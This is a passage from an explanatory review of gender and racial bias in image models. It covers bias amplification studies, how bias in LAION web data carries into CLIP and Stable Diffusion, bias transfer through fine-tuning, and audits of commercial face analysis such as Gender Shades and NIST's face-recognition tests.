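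For COCO, leakage from the model's output fell by seven percentage points after balancing, and only the excess over the labels stayed the same. The result therefore does not show that balancing achieves nothing, though it is sometimes read that way. The balanced set was also much smaller (6,156 pictures instead of 22,826), and the model trained on it was less accurate. Part of the excess may arise because the classifier received yes-or-no answers from the labels but raw scores from the model. Raw scores hold more information, so even a model that amplified nothing might show some excess.

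Zhao's constraints did not reduce leakage from a COCO model that also predicted gender (73.2% before, 73.3% after). An adversarial method worked better. It trains a second network to predict gender from the main model's internal representation, and penalizes the main model when the prediction is correct. On COCO, this cut excess leakage from 9.9 to 4.6 points with a small loss of accuracy. Blacking out every person cut it by a similar amount, but the model then missed many more objects.

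Researchers still use and adapt these measures. *DPA* (2024) combines a trained guesser, as in leakage, with Wang and Russakovsky's two directions. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) applies the directional measure to a model's answers to questions about pictures.

### When models amplify and when they don't

Researchers can't vary the strength of a gender skew in real photographs without changing much else, so Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used artificial groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They randomly divided the object categories in standard sets of small pictures into two classes, then inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. Inverted and normal pictures stood in for women and men. In one version, they inverted 80% of one class and 20% of the other, so inversion predicted the class even though it had nothing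 to do with the objects shown. They measured bias amplification in one direction, from group to class.

Amplification was zero when the data had no skew, and generally grew as the skew increased. It returned to zero when inversion predicted the class perfectly, because the skew could not go any higher. On the harder set of pictures, amplification was negative at that point, meaning the predictions were less skewed than the data. Hall and colleagues think this happened because the model sometimes failed to recognise the inversion.

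Bias amplification changed considerably during training. It was high early on, when the model relied mostly on inversion, which is easy to detect. It fell as the model learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly near the end. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model had to predict inversion and the objects formed the groups, the early predictions were less skewed than the data. They also tested blends of two pictures, one showing the class and one showing the group. The model dampened the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was dominant. This could explain why the classifier in the Kinetics check coped with women playing poker but misclassified many older people crying.

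Medium-sized models amplified bias the least. Very small models amplified it more, probably because they could learn only the easy cue. Very large models also amplified it more, perhaps because they could learn both cues and used the group to become more confident. Training set size had the opposite pattern, with the least amplification for very small and very large sets. A model that has seen few examples may not have learned the skew at all.

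Tuning a model for accuracy alone won't necessarily produce the least biased version. During training, bias amplification mostly fell as accuracy rose. But among finished models, the larger ones were always more accurate, while amplification began to rise again beyond a certain size. Accuracy was highest and amplification lowest at different settings of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's internal numbers small.

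*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical study, also finds that models can either amplify or reduce bias, although it defines amplification differently. It compares the gap in error between two groups when they share one model with the gap when each group has its own. The model amplifies bias if sharing widens the gap. In the simple linear models the paper analyses, this can happen even when the groups are equally large and no misleading cue exists, and stopping training earlier can prevent it.

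Models therefore do not always amplify bias, but it is less certain how far Hall's curves apply to gender. A classifier could recognise inverted pictures with 96% to 100% accuracy, and inversion changes every picture in the same way. Gender is easy to see in a portrait but not in a distant skier, and it is correlated with clothes, poses and settings that are themselves clues to the activity. Wang and Russakovsky offer some evidence from real faces. When they trained models to predict "young" or "big nose" from CelebA portraits, amplification clearly depended on how skewed the training data were. It differed no more between three model designs than between repeated runs of the same design.

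### Skewing a video dataset on purpose

In *Privacy Beyond Pixels*, Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025) built a test from NTU, a video dataset in which 40 people each perform the same 60 everyday actions. They selected equal numbers of women and men, with equal numbers of clips for every action. Then they removed clips until men appeared in 95% of the training clips for every action except brushing hair, where women appeared in 95%. A second version swaps the proportions of women and men.

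With 100 clips per action, women would appear in 390 of the 6,000 training clips. Hair brushing would account for 95 of those 390 clips, but only 5 of the 5,610 clips of men. A woman on screen is therefore a strong hint of hair brushing, and the classifier can mislabel clips of women doing anything else.

Fioresi and colleagues tested these classifiers on equal numbers of clips of women and men. They also tested one on Toyota Smarthome, a dataset of 18 older people doing 31 daily activities, without changing the dataset's natural imbalance.

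| Training data | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Gap | Gap after anonymising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU, 95% men except hair brushing | 46.78% | 56.20% | 9.42 | 5.44 |
| NTU, 95% women except hair brushing | 55.23% | 50.23% | 5.00 | 4.03 |
| Toyota Smarthome | 65.15% | 70.90% | 5.75 | 3.48 |

In NTU, reversing the ratio reversed the gap, which is good evidence that the training mix caused most of it. If the effects simply add up, being the rare gender lowers accuracy by about seven percentage points, and men score about two points higher whichever gender is rare. But the rare gender both has few clips and is misleadingly linked to one action, so the experiment doesn't separate the influence of each. Fioresi and colleagues report that inverting the ratio for that action alone lowered overall accuracy and opened a gap, so the link does seem to matter.

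The last column shows results with a small added network that removes information shared by all the frames of a clip, such as skin colour and clothing, and keeps the movement. The network narrowed every gap and slightly raised overall accuracy. The classifiers had evidently been relying partly on people's appearance, even where doing so made them less accurate.

The NTU skew of 95 to 5 in every class is far stronger than any that auditors have found across a whole dataset. In imSitu, for example, only about half of the activities have at least 70% of one gender. The NTU test therefore probably exaggerates the effect of a typical imbalance. It may be too mild in another respect, because everyone in NTU performs every action in varied scenes, so the setting provides few clues. In ordinary footage, a gender skew usually comes with matching places, clothes and objects, and a classifier can learn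 all of them together.

Toyota Smarthome is closer to ordinary footage, but its accuracy gap between women and men is harder to explain. The overall accuracy of 67.02% implies that about two thirds of the test clips show women, so a shortage of women probably did not cause the gap, unless the training clips had a very different mix. Women and men may have done different activities, some of which are harder to recognise. With only 18 people in the dataset, one or two women who often had their backs to the camera could also account for much of the difference.

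## Tracing bias from web-scale data into pretrained models

CLIP and Stable Diffusion were trained on at least hundreds of millions of captioned web images, and retraining them repeatedly with different mixes of women and men would be very expensive. Most researchers instead compare what the images contain with how the trained models behave. They have found a clear statistical link between bias in web data and bias in the models pretrained on it, but a much less consistent link between bias in pretrained models and bias in the systems adapted from them.

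### Labelling 200 million people

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled the people in almost the whole dataset. Some links had gone dead, so their September 2022 copy held 375.7 million image-text pairs, about 91% of the original. Detection software drew a box around each person it found. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels matched human ones less than 90% of the time. This left about 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

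To label gender, they first had three vision-language models sort 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed (several people of different genders) and unclear. They kept 100,000 boxes on which all three models agreed, although agreement between two was enough for some mixed boxes. They then fine-tuned a classifier on these boxes and used it to label the whole dataset. A similar classifier assigned one of seven perceived races or ethnicities.

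The human checks were small but mostly reassuring. One annotator looked at 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In 10%, a box was drawn around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5%, someone had no box. Two annotators also labelled 648 images for gender and race. The classifier never confused women with men, but it sometimes assigned a gender where the annotators chose "unclear" or "mixed", for instance from the clothes of a mostly hidden person. On race and ethnicity, it agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (0.64 and 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so those labels are much more subjective than the gender labels.

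Of the boxes, 42% show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Men are therefore about 55% of the people with a gender label, a smaller majority than in COCO or ImageNet. Only 17% of the images show both women and men.

The groups differ more in their captions than in their numbers. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "suspect", and compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the dataset. Men appeared 57% more often than expected. If men are slightly over half of the people in images that show only one gender, more than four fifths of the images with crime words would show men. People perceived as Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as expected, and people perceived as Black appeared 51% more often.

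The baseline here is the dataset itself, not crime statistics. A caption describes the whole picture, so a man shown with a crime-related caption may be a detective, a victim or an actor. Some of the listed words, such as "battery", are also ambiguous. But CLIP learns from the pairing of image and caption whatever the man's role is, so even pairings in which he isn't a criminal can strengthen its association between men and crime.

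### What the counts predict

Girrbach and colleagues then tested how well such counts predict the behaviour of trained models. They took words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", from Guilbeault and colleagues' study of Google images. They added terms from *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), which had looked for occupational stereotypes in part of LAION-400M. They kept the words that appeared at least 100 times in the dataset, which left 2,261 from the Google study and 356 from the other list. For each word, they took the images whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

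For CLIP, they measured how much closer a word's embedding lies to images of women than to images of men:

d(word) = (average similarity to images of women − average similarity to images of men) ÷ standard deviation of the similarities to all these images.

Similarity here is cosine similarity. Suppose the embedding of "mechanic" has an average similarity of 0.20 to images of women and 0.22 to images of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then d is −1, which means the word is more closely associated with images of men. Dividing by the standard deviation puts words on a common scale, even if similarities vary more for some words than others.

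For the image generator Stable Diffusion, the researchers used the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the word. They aimed for 100 pictures per word, each showing exactly one person of recognisable gender, and calculated the share that showed women.

They then fitted a straight line:

predicted model bias = a + b × women's share in the data.

The fit is summarised by R², which is 1 when the line predicts every word's bias exactly and 0 when it does no better than giving every word the average:

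R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average).

With the word list from the Google study, R² for CLIP was 0.71 on test images from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 on two other image collections. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. The fit was looser for the other list, which has more adjectives and other words that often appear in captions without people. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three percentage points. The same analysis for race and ethnicity was inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't white.

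Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This percentage measures how well the data predict differences in bias between words, not the amount of bias. Suppose women appear in 20%, 50% and 80% of the training images for three words, and a generator draws them in 10%, 25% and 40% of its pictures. A straight line fits these figures perfectly, so R² is 1, even though the generator halves women's share for each word. Predictions for single words are also rough. With an R² of 0.64, the typical error is still 60% as large as the typical difference between a word's bias and the average.

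The word list may also inflate the fit. It comes from a study whose categories included "chairwoman" and "guy", and any model that has learned what these words mean will associate them with one gender. Such associations raise R² even though they reflect the words' definitions rather than stereotypes.

A high R² doesn't prove that the counts caused the bias, because nobody changed the data to see whether the bias changed too. A CLIP model trained from scratch only on LAION-400M must have learned its associations there, but not necessarily from captions that contain the word being tested. It may link "sailor" to men partly through captions about beards or the navy. If so, adding pictures of female sailors might change the model less than the fitted line predicts. The result for Stable Diffusion is even harder to interpret, because it trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B. LAION-400M predicts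 Stable Diffusion's bias about as well as CLIP's, so another large sample of the English-language web might predict it just as well. To test causation, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model, as some have done by rebalancing CLIP's training data.

### Why Stable Diffusion seems to exaggerate

Since R² can't show whether a model exaggerates, the levels of bias need a separate comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made one for 62 occupations. They generated 500 images per occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then compared these with 500 training images per occupation whose captions contained its name. Their measure of bias amplification is

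|women's share of generated images − 50| − |women's share of training images − 50|.

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

However, the prompts don't mention gender, while 59.5% of the training captions do. Caption writers mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. Among images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% for men. For engineers, women appeared in 40% of the images whose captions mentioned gender and in 10% of the others. The model's 10% therefore matches the training images whose captions, like the prompts, don't mention gender.

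Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with better-matched texts.

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | The four standard prompts | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | The four standard prompts | 8.66 |
| The captions most similar to the prompt | The four standard prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | The four standard prompts | 4.35 |
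| Any caption naming the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 |
| Captions without gender words | The same captions | 2.05 |

Similarity matters for reasons other than gender. Many training captions with the word "president" are about heads of companies or associations, while the model mostly draws a head of state. The 0.68 in the table is low partly because many of the captions specify a gender, which the model then drew correctly 98% of the time. The 2.05 for captions without gender words is a fairer estimate and is still statistically different from zero.

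Mismatched captions don't explain all of the amplification. Even with the best-matched captions, it was 1.11 points for the prompt asking for a face and 8.72 points for the one asking for a "portrait photo". The model usually generated a man for a portrait photo of an attorney, but usually a woman for an attorney "at work". The averages also leave out occupations where the model reversed the bias, so that the training data leaned towards one gender and the generated images towards the other.

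The explanation matters for choosing a remedy, even though someone who types "engineer" gets men in nine of ten pictures either way. If the model has learned that an engineer of unstated gender is usually a man, rewriting the training captions could help, and Seshadri and colleagues suggest doing so. Their finding may also account for some of the variation that the linear fit in the LAION-400M study did not explain, because that study did not separate captions with gender words from those without.

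### Larger crawls

Some evidence suggests that models trained on more web data are more biased. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), Birhane and colleagues compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M and on the 2 billion English image-text pairs of LAION-2B. They gave the models portraits from the Chicago Face Database and a list of labels that included "human being" and "criminal". The model trained on LAION-400M labeled 21.2% of the Black women "criminal", and the one trained on LAION-2B labeled 41.3% of them that way. Across the portraits, the share labeled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%. Few real applications would offer such labels, and a comparison of two models can't separate the effect of dataset size from other differences between them.

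Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open version trained with the same objective but on LAION's data. They conclude that larger models and datasets are not automatically fairer, and that the source of the data matters most. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examined 43 CLIP models. Human-like impressions of traits that a face can't show, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in the models trained on the largest dataset, possibly because a model needs a great many examples to pick up subtle prejudices.

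Two broader comparisons complicate this account. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, studied 131 CLIP models. They used association tests, including one that Steed and Caliskan introduced for images in 2021. That test takes pictures of two groups of people and of two kinds of content, such as pleasant and unpleasant things. Each picture of a person gets a score:

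score = average similarity to pleasant pictures − average similarity to unpleasant pictures.

The bias is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. A permutation test then estimates how likely a difference this large is to arise by chance (*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, 2022). The LAION-400M study uses a simpler measure of CLIP's bias, which compares one word with images of two groups.

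Ghate and colleagues found that the choice of training dataset predicted a model's bias, but the dataset's size did not. Models trained on DFN, which was filtered by a neural network to keep good image-text pairs, scored 0.61 standard deviations higher on bias than models trained on a reference dataset. For models trained on LAION's data, the difference was 0.33. They conclude that filtering for quality tends to increase social bias. The tests are a poor basis for that conclusion, because 8 of the 26 compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. A model that has learned that flowers are pleasant gets a higher "bias" score, and scores on these tests rose with general accuracy. In the gender tests, the expected bias is an association between women and pleasantness, which has little to do with stereotypes about housework or careers.

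In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested how well 194 models identify blond hair in CelebA images. They scored each model by its accuracy on the combination of gender and hair colour it classified worst, typically blond men. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.57). With the same data and settings, larger models scored slightly lower on average.

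Sarridis and colleagues also report that curated data raised worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points over unfiltered data of similar size. That gain came from a test with cars, where the background and a nearby object can mislead the model. On the hair test, the same two datasets gave almost equal scores, 78.0% and 77.7%, so the comparison offers little evidence that curation reduces gender bias.

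These results can all be true, because a larger crawl contains more blond men, which helps a model recognise them, and more captions that link certain faces to crime, which the model can also learn.

### Who passes the quality filter

Hong and colleagues directly counted what the CLIP filter removes. They applied Amazon's face-analysis software to images from CommonPool, a collection of web images for research on filtering, and examined about 11,000 that showed a single face. Images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Men's share of the images rose modestly, from about 59% to 62%.

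The filter also removed older women at a higher rate than older men, but boys at a higher rate than girls. In both cases, the group that already had fewer images lost a larger share of them. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words, although the filter was not designed to detect offensive content.

Some of the differences in captions follow stereotypes. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed the filter more often when they mentioned a man, and captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned a woman. If CLIP scores stereotypical captions as better matches for their images, a filter based on CLIP will keep more stereotypical pairs, and models trained on the filtered data will learn from them.

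These changes may or may not make the next model more biased. *FairDeDup* (2024) is one of the few studies to change the data and retrain. It compared CLIP-style models trained on the full LAION-400M dataset with models trained on a version without near-duplicates. Removing the near-duplicates strengthened some biases and weakened others.

### What survives fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that fine-tuning doesn't always overwrite what a pretrained model learned from the web. They reported bias transfer from standard pretraining datasets such as ImageNet, and showed that a bias could persist even after they removed it from the dataset used to adapt the model.

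Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. To get a highly biased pretrained model, they trained one on CelebA only to classify gender. For comparison, they trained three others to recognise hats, bangs and the "Chubby" label. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,024 portraits to recognise one of 11 other attributes, such as glasses or earrings. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in false positives, such as predicting earrings where there were none.

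The gender-trained model gave more biased results than all three other models for only four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Inherited bias was stronger when the attribute was closely correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and when it was harder to see than gender. The bias also faded with more fine-tuning images, at around 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

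Even a small dataset with the right mix could offset much of the inherited bias. In one case, raising women's share of the pictures with an attribute from 20% to 30% almost halved the bias without lowering performance.

Wang and Russakovsky think the two studies' results differ because Salman and colleagues froze some of the pretrained model's layers during fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer, and describe their results as an upper limit on what fine-tuning can achieve. A company that keeps the pretrained model fixed and trains only a small addition may therefore see less improvement.

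### Adapted CLIP models

Ramos and colleagues tested bias transfer in systems that answer questions about pictures or write captions. They started from 29 CLIP models and measured bias before adaptation in two ways. One was whether a model matched images to their captions equally well for each group. They recorded how often the correct caption was among the model's top five, and converted the rates into shares that add up to 1. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of these shares from an equal split:

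bias = sum over groups of share × ln (share ÷ equal share).

If the model succeeds on 60% of the images of men and 50% of the images of women, the shares are 0.545 and 0.455, and the bias is 0.004. The bias is zero when the success rates are equal.

The other measure, MaxSkew, tests for stereotypes. Given a text such as "a smart person", the model selects the 1,000 closest faces from a large set. MaxSkew is the logarithm of the largest ratio between a group's share of the selection and its share of the whole set. If men are half of the set and 70% of the selection, MaxSkew is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5), or 0.34.

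To study adaptation, Ramos and colleagues chose ten of the models with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model and trained a small network between the two, leaving CLIP and the language model frozen. Then they measured performance gaps between groups, the directional bias amplification of the answers, and how much more easily a classifier could guess a group from the generated captions than from human ones.

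Across 28 combinations of measures and attributes, no correlation between bias before and after adaptation was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between ethnicity bias before adaptation and skin-tone bias afterwards. But with only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

Unstable scores may also have hidden a link. When the researchers measured the 29 original models on particular kinds of picture, the ranking changed considerably. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars. Some kinds of picture may have had only a little over 100 images, so part of the change could be noise. Even so, a single bias score is a weak predictor of how biased a model will be on the pictures in a particular product.

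Another explanation, from Ramos and colleagues, is that adaptation makes the models more alike, because every connecting network has to translate CLIP's embeddings into a form that the same frozen language model can use. To check this, they calculated each model's similarity score for every pair of images, then compared the scores across models. Agreement between models averaged 0.940 before adaptation and 0.994 after. This fits their explanation, although they didn't try adapting the language model as well, which would have tested it more directly.

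### Whether the findings conflict

The LAION-400M study found a strong link between bias in the training data and bias in the model, while Ramos and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's bias and that of its adapted versions. These results are compatible because the first study compared words within a model and the second compared models. Suppose ten CLIP models all associate "nurse" with women and "mechanic" with men, as their training data do, and differ only slightly in how strongly. In all ten, the share of women in the data for each word would predict the model's bias on that word well. But the small differences between the models might not predict which adapted versions are more biased, even if every adapted version kept both stereotypes.

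This possibility is realistic because the models Ramos and colleagues used were all trained on versions of LAION's data, according to Ghate and colleagues' description of the same set. If the adapted models became nearly identical, they may all have ended up with the same bias. The correlations show that choosing the least biased of several similar CLIP models is unlikely to make an adapted system much fairer, but not that adaptation removes bias.

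The measures also differ. Ramos and colleagues used several that test whether a system performs equally well for each group, which doesn't depend directly on whether it links "nurse" to women. A closer test would repeat the LAION-400M study's comparison on an adapted model, checking for each word whether the model's captions still follow women's share in the original web data.

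## Audits of commercial face analysis and image tagging

Anyone can examine the captions in LAION-400M, but companies that sell face analysis or image tagging seldom disclose their training data. Like any customer, though, an auditor can submit photographs and get labels back. If the gender, skin tone or occupation of the people in the photographs is already known, the auditor can compare the results for different groups.

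### Gender Shades

Developers judge face software by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test photographs. A high score is weak evidence that the software is accurate for any group that the benchmark mostly leaves out. One face recognition system reached 97.35% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark in which an estimated 77.5% of the people are male and 83.5% are White. The system's developers did not report separate results by gender or race.

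In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) checked who appears in two newer benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience. They labelled skin type rather than race, because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and grouped its six skin types into "lighter" (I to III) and "darker" (IV to VI). This grouping makes the results less sensitive to labels that are off by one type, an easy mistake when working from photographs.

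| Share of people | IJB-A | Adience | Pilot Parliaments Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% |

Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A are darker-skinned women, even though the US government designed it to be geographically diverse. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high shares of women in parliament and their range of skin tones. A dermatologist made the final decision on each skin type, and the gender labels came from names, titles and appearance.

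In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

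The paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of "woman" answers that are wrong. But its figures are consistent only if the rate is the share of women the classifier labelled as men, and the reverse for men, which is the reading used here.

Most of the errors were women misclassified as men. The published rates imply that Face++ misclassified about 120 of the 566 women and about 5 of the 704 men. Some of that gap may come from the cut-off score Megvii set for separating "woman" from "man", which customers could not adjust. A different cut-off would have reduced errors on women but increased errors on men. It would not have fixed IBM's classifier, which also did badly on darker-skinned men.

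Skin type in this benchmark nearly coincides with continent, and the European portraits tended to be sharper and less varied in pose than the African ones. To see whether picture quality explained the result, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits are high quality and the members' skin tones vary most. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8% (Microsoft), 33.1% (IBM) and 36.0% (Face++), and no classifier misclassified a lighter-skinned woman. There were only 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for them could be as high as about 10%, still far below the rates for darker-skinned women.

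Picture quality is therefore not the main explanation. Buolamwini and Gebru do not conclude that skin tone itself causes the errors, because it may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data. They could not check this because none of the companies' documentation identified the training data.

### The retest

The three companies received the findings in December 2017, before the press reported them, and each released a new version within 190 days. In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

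| Error rate for darker-skinned women | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Neither Amazon nor Kairos misclassified any lighter-skinned men. Public naming seems to have pushed the first three companies to act, but nobody knows how Amazon's and Kairos's products performed in 2017, so they may have improved as well. The gains may also be smaller on other pictures. The companies did not have the benchmark, but a company could have rebuilt it from the description in the 2018 paper and tuned a classifier to it.

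IBM's own version of the test put its error rate for darker-skinned women at 3.46%, compared with 17% in the audit. IBM counted only answers in which its system had at least 99% confidence, while the auditors accepted whichever gender the system rated more likely. Both figures can be right, but IBM's excludes the faces on which its system was least confident.

IBM said its contact with Buolamwini had been fruitful and had informed a new database of a million faces, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). Microsoft declined to comment, Megvii did not reply, and Amazon disputed the results.

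### Amazon's objections

Amazon's Rekognition can describe a face (face analysis) or match it to a person (face recognition). In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, objected that the audit had tested analysis but drawn conclusions about recognition. The think tank ITIF drew the same distinction in its *Note to Press* (2019). The distinction is valid, because a system can misjudge a woman's gender and still match her to her passport photograph. The 31.4% therefore doesn't directly measure how often Rekognition would identify the wrong suspect, but it is still an error rate for a feature that Amazon sold.

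Wood also complained that the auditors had not stated a confidence threshold and had used a version that Amazon replaced in November 2018. Amazon tested the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in gender classification between the groups. But Amazon gave no accuracy figures or breakdown by skin tone. A category such as "African American" covers a wide range of skin tones, so a sample drawn mostly from the lighter end could miss higher error rates on darker skin.

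Buolamwini replied that confidence scores can be high for wrong answers, that customers often keep default settings, and that some still use old versions, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The practice of one of Amazon's police customers supported her point about settings. Amazon recommended a 99% confidence threshold for police work, but the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told reporters that it used none. It later added that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

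About 45 researchers then signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*. In June 2020, during protests over racial equality in the United States, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to the police without a federal law, and IBM left the market.

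### False matches and false non-matches

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers have never seen. An algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the pair counts as a match if the score reaches a threshold.

A false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below the system's threshold for a match. At an airport gate, this delays the traveller. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and it can lead to a wrongful accusation. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face surveillance for five years, after its system produced thousands of false matches. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.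 Most systems apply one threshold to everybody, which can give very different error rates for different groups.

False match rates look tiny until someone searches a large collection, called a gallery. If the algorithm compares the new photograph with each of N people in turn, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − false match rate)^N, or roughly N × false match rate when the result is small.

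NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives a hypothetical example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. In this example, the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. A woman who isn't in the gallery has about an 18% chance of matching someone in it, while a man who isn't in it has a 0.8% chance, even though the gallery holds four times as many men.

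One face recognition algorithm that NIST uses as an example falsely matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. These groups differ in age and country as well as sex. For Nigerian men over 65, NIST's chart gives a rate of about 1 in 590 (−2.77 on its logarithmic scale), so among Nigerians over 65, the rate for women is about eight times the rate for men.

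NIST also runs searches on a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions. In one example, searches for women who were not in the gallery produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. But the gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women (94,115, compared with 27,994 East European women), which gave the algorithm more chances to make a false match. Adjusting for this lowers the ratio to about 60.

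NIST's own correction for group size gives similarly large gaps for some algorithms and small ones for others. With one algorithm, the corrected rate for West African women was about 60 times the rate for East European women and 125 times the rate for East European men. The rate for East European women was therefore only about twice that for East European men, so region mattered far more than sex. With another algorithm, the rate for West African women was only about four times that for East European women. The correction assumes that a search compares the photograph with each person separately, which some algorithms don't do.

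These are examples, not averages, but they are consistent with NIST's general summary. False matches are more common for women, for African and Asian faces, and for the old and the very young, with exceptions. False non-matches differ much less between groups. NIST's earlier study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), used 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people. Most of the photograph collections record country of birth but not race, so the study uses country as a stand-in for race, and only for countries with little long-distance immigration.

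Better accuracy has not removed the gaps. Patrick Grother of NIST showed that ten algorithms could match photographs of him in deep shadow or full profile to his 2004 portrait, in a database with 12 million other people. Grother (2026) still lists demographics among the caveats in *Face Recognition*.

### Tags for members of Congress

General image-tagging services return a short list of words for any photograph. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues submitted the official portraits of members of the 115th US Congress to Google Cloud Vision, then repeated the test with Amazon's and Microsoft's services. The portraits make a good test because their subjects all have the same job, wear business clothes and look at the camera.

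Google's service gave women an average of 5.3 labels about the body or physical traits, compared with 1.8 for men, and 3.0 labels about occupation, compared with 4.7 for men. These averages are adjusted for age, race and party. The service labeled Senator Steve Daines "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson", and Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard "television presenter", "black hair" and "smiling". "Television presenter" was the only occupation it gave to women more often than to men.

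Amazon's service labelled men "attorney" and "executive", and labelled some women "girl" or "kid", although everyone in the portraits was at least 34. Microsoft's service returned the labels "kitchen" and "cake" for portraits of women that showed neither.

Microsoft's kitchens are plain errors, but most of Google's labels were correct. Crowd workers who checked 9,250 pictures that the politicians had posted on Twitter usually agreed with them. The bias lies in which of the many correct labels the service returns. Schwemmer and colleagues test for this by asking whether people who share a feature are equally likely to get the label for it:

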